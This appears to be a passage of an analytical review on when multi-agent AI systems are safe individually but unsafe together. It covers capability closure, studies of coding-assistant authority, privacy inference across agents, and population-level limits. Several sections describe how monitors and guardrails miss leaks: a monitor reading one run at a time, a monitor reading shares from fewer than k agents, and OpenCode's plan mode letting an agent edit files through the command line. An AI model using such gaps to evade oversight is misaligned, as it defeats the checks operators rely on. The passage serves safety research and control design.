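Spera's central theorem is that two agents can each be safe alone but unsafe together. The proof uses a rule with two premises and gives one premise to each agent. Checking agents individually is therefore not enough, but checking pairs would catch this problem. Only an example with at least three agents, like the one above, can show that pairwise checks also fail in some cases.

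The paper also claims that "pairwise" graph models cannot represent the failure. It uses "pairwise" to describe rules that lead from one capability to another, not pairs of agents. When every rule has a single premise, the team's closure is the union of the agents' closures, so a team of safe agents is always safe and the property has arity one.

Spera also argues that the check cannot be split into checks on individual agents or pairs, because detecting new capabilities is P-complete, which suggests that parallel computers cannot speed it up much. This conclusion does not follow, because the problem takes a single set of capabilities as its input and is therefore just as hard when one agent holds them all.

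Calling a property "emergent" does not settle whether pairwise constraints can express it. Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, call a property emergent if it differs from the conjunction of the single-agent specifications, which is true of every property with arity two or more. In one of their simulations, two agents take the shortest paths to their targets, reach a doorway at the same moment and block each other, which a check on pairs could detect.

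A central registry that knows what every agent holds can compute the closure of the combined set, however many items an unsafe combination requires. Spera instead suggests listing all minimal unsafe sets in advance. Checking whether a given set belongs on the list is easy, because we can compute its closure, then compute it again without each member in turn. This contradicts Spera's claim that the problem is coNP-complete, which would make a fast method unlikely. The obstacle is the length of the list. If a forbidden result takes 20 steps and either of two tools is enough for each step, 40 tools produce more than a million minimal unsafe sets.

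### Evidence from benchmarks and coding assistants

Rules with several premises seem to be common. Spera examined 900 recorded or specified sequences of tool use from two public benchmarks and found joint dependencies in 42.6% of them (47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench). An automatic procedure marked a sequence if some step needed several earlier capabilities together. Two people labelled a tenth of the ToolBench sequences by hand and largely agreed with each other (Cohen's kappa 0.81), while TaskBench supplies its own dependency graphs. Tests on two further benchmarks were still pending.

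The figure measures how tasks depend on tools, not how often agents combine into unsafe coalitions. Most of these dependencies may be harmless, such as needing both flight and hotel prices to find the cheapest trip. Spera also has a commercial interest in the technique, since Spera works for the company Minerva CQ and the paper reports a provisional patent on the methods.

Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorityLens*, studied coalitions directly in three AI coding assistants. They listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project folder, and worked out which participants could bring about each one. The participants include the human user and any AI reviewer, as well as the assistant itself. The table shows the smallest number that must act together:

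| Configuration | Possible outcomes | One participant | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, asking for approval | 597 | 318 | 279 | 0 |
| Codex, full access | 599 | 599 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenCode, build or plan mode | 537 | 537 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI, default | 552 | 79 | 473 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI, default with AI review | 552 | 11 | 68 | 473 |

Full access barely changes what Codex can do, but it lets the assistant do all of it alone. In Gemini CLI, almost every outcome requires one more participant when the AI reviewer is used.

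These numbers give the size of the smallest group that can cause an outcome. The arity of a rule forbidding the outcome depends instead on the size of the largest minimal coalition. If agent 1 can delete a database alone and agents 2, 3 and 4 can delete it only together, the smallest coalition has one member, but the rule has arity three.

Adding agents does not necessarily make an outcome harder to cause. Chen and colleagues found that agents started by the Codex assistant have the same authority as the assistant, so each is another way to reach the same outcomes. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026) makes the related point that splitting a component into several under common control does not add independent members to a coalition.

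### Secrets divided among agents

Pieces of information that are harmless separately can also be sensitive when combined. For example, threshold secret sharing, a method from cryptography, divides a secret among n agents so that any k of them can recover it together, but any k − 1 learn nothing about it.

Take k = 3 and let the secret s be a whole number from 0 to 10. All calculations keep only the remainder after division by 11. We choose two random numbers a and b from the same range and give agent i the share

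p(i) = s + ai + bi².

Agents 1, 2 and 3 can recover the secret from

s = 3p(1) − 3p(2) + p(3),

because the terms with a and b cancel. With s = 7, a = 4 and b = 5, their shares are 5, 2 and 9. The formula gives 15 − 6 + 9 = 18, which leaves 7.

Together, agents 1 and 2 know only that s = 9 + p(3). For each possible secret, exactly one choice of a and b produces the shares 5 and 2. Since all choices were equally likely, the two shares do not change the probability of any secret. The same holds for any k if we use a random polynomial of degree k − 1 and a prime number larger than n. Any k points determine such a polynomial, but with only k − 1 points, there is a polynomial that fits them for every possible secret.

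If each agent either keeps or leaks its share, the secret stays hidden as long as at most k − 1 agents leak. This is a cap with arity k. Reading the messages of k − 1 agents does not help a monitor, because their shares look like independent random numbers whatever the secret is.

Ordinary data rarely has such a sharp threshold. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) gives an example with three agents. One can match customer numbers to names, another has each customer's purchases, and the third has insurance claims. By questioning all three, an attacker learns that John is monitoring himself for a heart condition, though he hasn't been diagnosed with one. But the names and purchases alone reveal that he bought a blood pressure monitor. A yes-or-no safety rule therefore needs a limit on how much an attacker may infer, and the rule's arity depends on that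 limit.

Patil and colleagues tested defences in 119 scenarios with questions that required several agents. The questions were sensitive in some scenarios and harmless in others. The attacker was a language model that received a correct plan for combining the answers. Three language models played the defending agents.

| Defence | Sensitive queries blocked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
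| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 31–39% (two of the models) | 64–76% |
| Each agent also infers the questioner's aim | 89–97% | 53–62% |
| Agents share their query records, and any one can block | 86–90% | 66–70% |

The shared record is an auxiliary variable that lets each agent consider what the others have disclosed. It allowed more harmless uses than guessing the attacker's aim did, but some sensitive queries still got through.

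*Beyond Disclosure* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a chain of lawful disclosures. A person confides in a friend, who mentions the secret at dinner, and a guest repeats it to the person's employer. The harm requires every disclosure, so the chain is a minimal violation made up of acts rather than agents.

We can check some rules only by comparing several runs of the same agent. Suppose a scheduling assistant is allowed to reveal when its user is free, but not why the user is busy. If it offers different times depending on whether a busy slot is a confidential interview or an ordinary meeting, the offers leak the reason. Each offer looks normal on its own, so we can detect the leak only by comparing two runs with the same free times.

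*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proves that a monitor cannot detect any such leak if it examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm. The rule constrains pairs of runs rather than pairs of agents. In the paper's test, nine language models almost always approved the individual actions but flagged the leak when given both runs. None of the six guardrails that Pandey and colleagues surveyed compares runs.

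### Limits for populations of AI agents

Several recent works consider limits on a whole population of agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a legal proposal, combines limits on each agent with ceilings on the agents' collective conduct and a policy on replication. A copy could have no more permissions than the agent that created it. The proposal calls for simulations to compare such arrangements, so it is not yet known how well they work.

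In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026), agents repeatedly decide whether to use a shared resource without knowing its capacity or how many other agents there are. If the resource can serve C agents at once, avoiding overload is a cap with arity C + 1. When capacity was scarce, more diverse models and learning from experience increased overload, while group formation reduced it.

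The right limit on harmful agents can depend on population size, whether it is set as a percentage or a number. *WolfSociety* (2026) simulates financial markets with some harmful agents. Larger societies failed at a smaller percentage of harmful agents, but a higher total number. A percentage cap that suits a small society would therefore be too loose for a large one, while a fixed number would be unnecessarily strict. The model in *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) has a threshold for population size itself. If collaboration is strong enough, populations above the threshold grow and those below it decline, even though no individual agent becomes more capable.

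*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns of harms that result from many individually reasonable actions and have no decisive contributor. There seems to be no clearly documented case among deployed software agents in which every agent and every pair followed the rules but their combined actions did harm. The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that they don't occur, because the same report notes that organisations discover incidents internally and do not share what they learn. GitHub (2026) attributes much of its rapid traffic growth to AI-assisted and agentic software development. It had nine incidents of degraded service in May 2026, but these facts do not establish that the combined load from agents caused any of them.

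Robotaxis are a closer example. In December 2025, a power cut disabled traffic lights across San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat dark signals as four-way stops but sometimes ask for confirmation. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, and the surge in requests created a backlog that delayed some cars and added to congestion. Each request followed the cars' design, and a few requests on their own would have been harmless.

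This account comes from the company, which attributes the gridlock mainly to the power cut and the disabled lights. The case also may not meet the condition on individuals and pairs. The legal scholar Smith notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that cars appeared to stop in intersections and active lanes, and that some blocked others. A check on one or two cars could detect these problems.

### What barrier methods would need

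Capabilities change in steps, so a barrier for them would work in discrete time. Let d be the smallest number of further capabilities that an administrator would have to grant before the team could reach a forbidden one. The barrier is h = d − 1, which is nonnegative exactly when the team is safe. In the publishing example, d is three when no agent holds anything and one when only the upload permission is missing. A gate that checks every grant must then refuse that permission. (Spera defines a similar distance, but it counts the forbidden capability itself as something one can add, so it never exceeds one.)

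The gate only needs to compute the closure after each proposed grant. Requiring d ≥ 2 would keep the team safe even if the gate missed one grant. The gate can check this margin by adding each remaining capability in turn and recomputing the closure.

Such a barrier requires a measurable state that includes what agents can do indirectly. OpenCode's plan mode restricts the main agent's built-in file editing, but Chen and colleagues found that the agent can still change files through the command line. A registry that recorded only the editing permission would underestimate the agent's capabilities. The registry must also record what an agent has already read, since withdrawing access does not erase the agent's copies.

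It also requires a model of how the state changes, which here is the list of rules. An unnecessary rule makes the gate too strict, but a missing one can make an unsafe team look safe. A new tool can add rules, so the gate has to recompute the closure whenever the tools change, even if no agent receives a new permission.

Finally, a controller must be able to intervene before an action takes effect. This is easiest when a shared service limits total requests, because the server can count them and refuse any above the limit, just as a charging controller can limit the total load. It is much harder when the agents belong to different organisations. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that no one has the authority to issue and revoke agent identities across an open population, and that no single operator can stop a failure that spreads through shared infrastructure.
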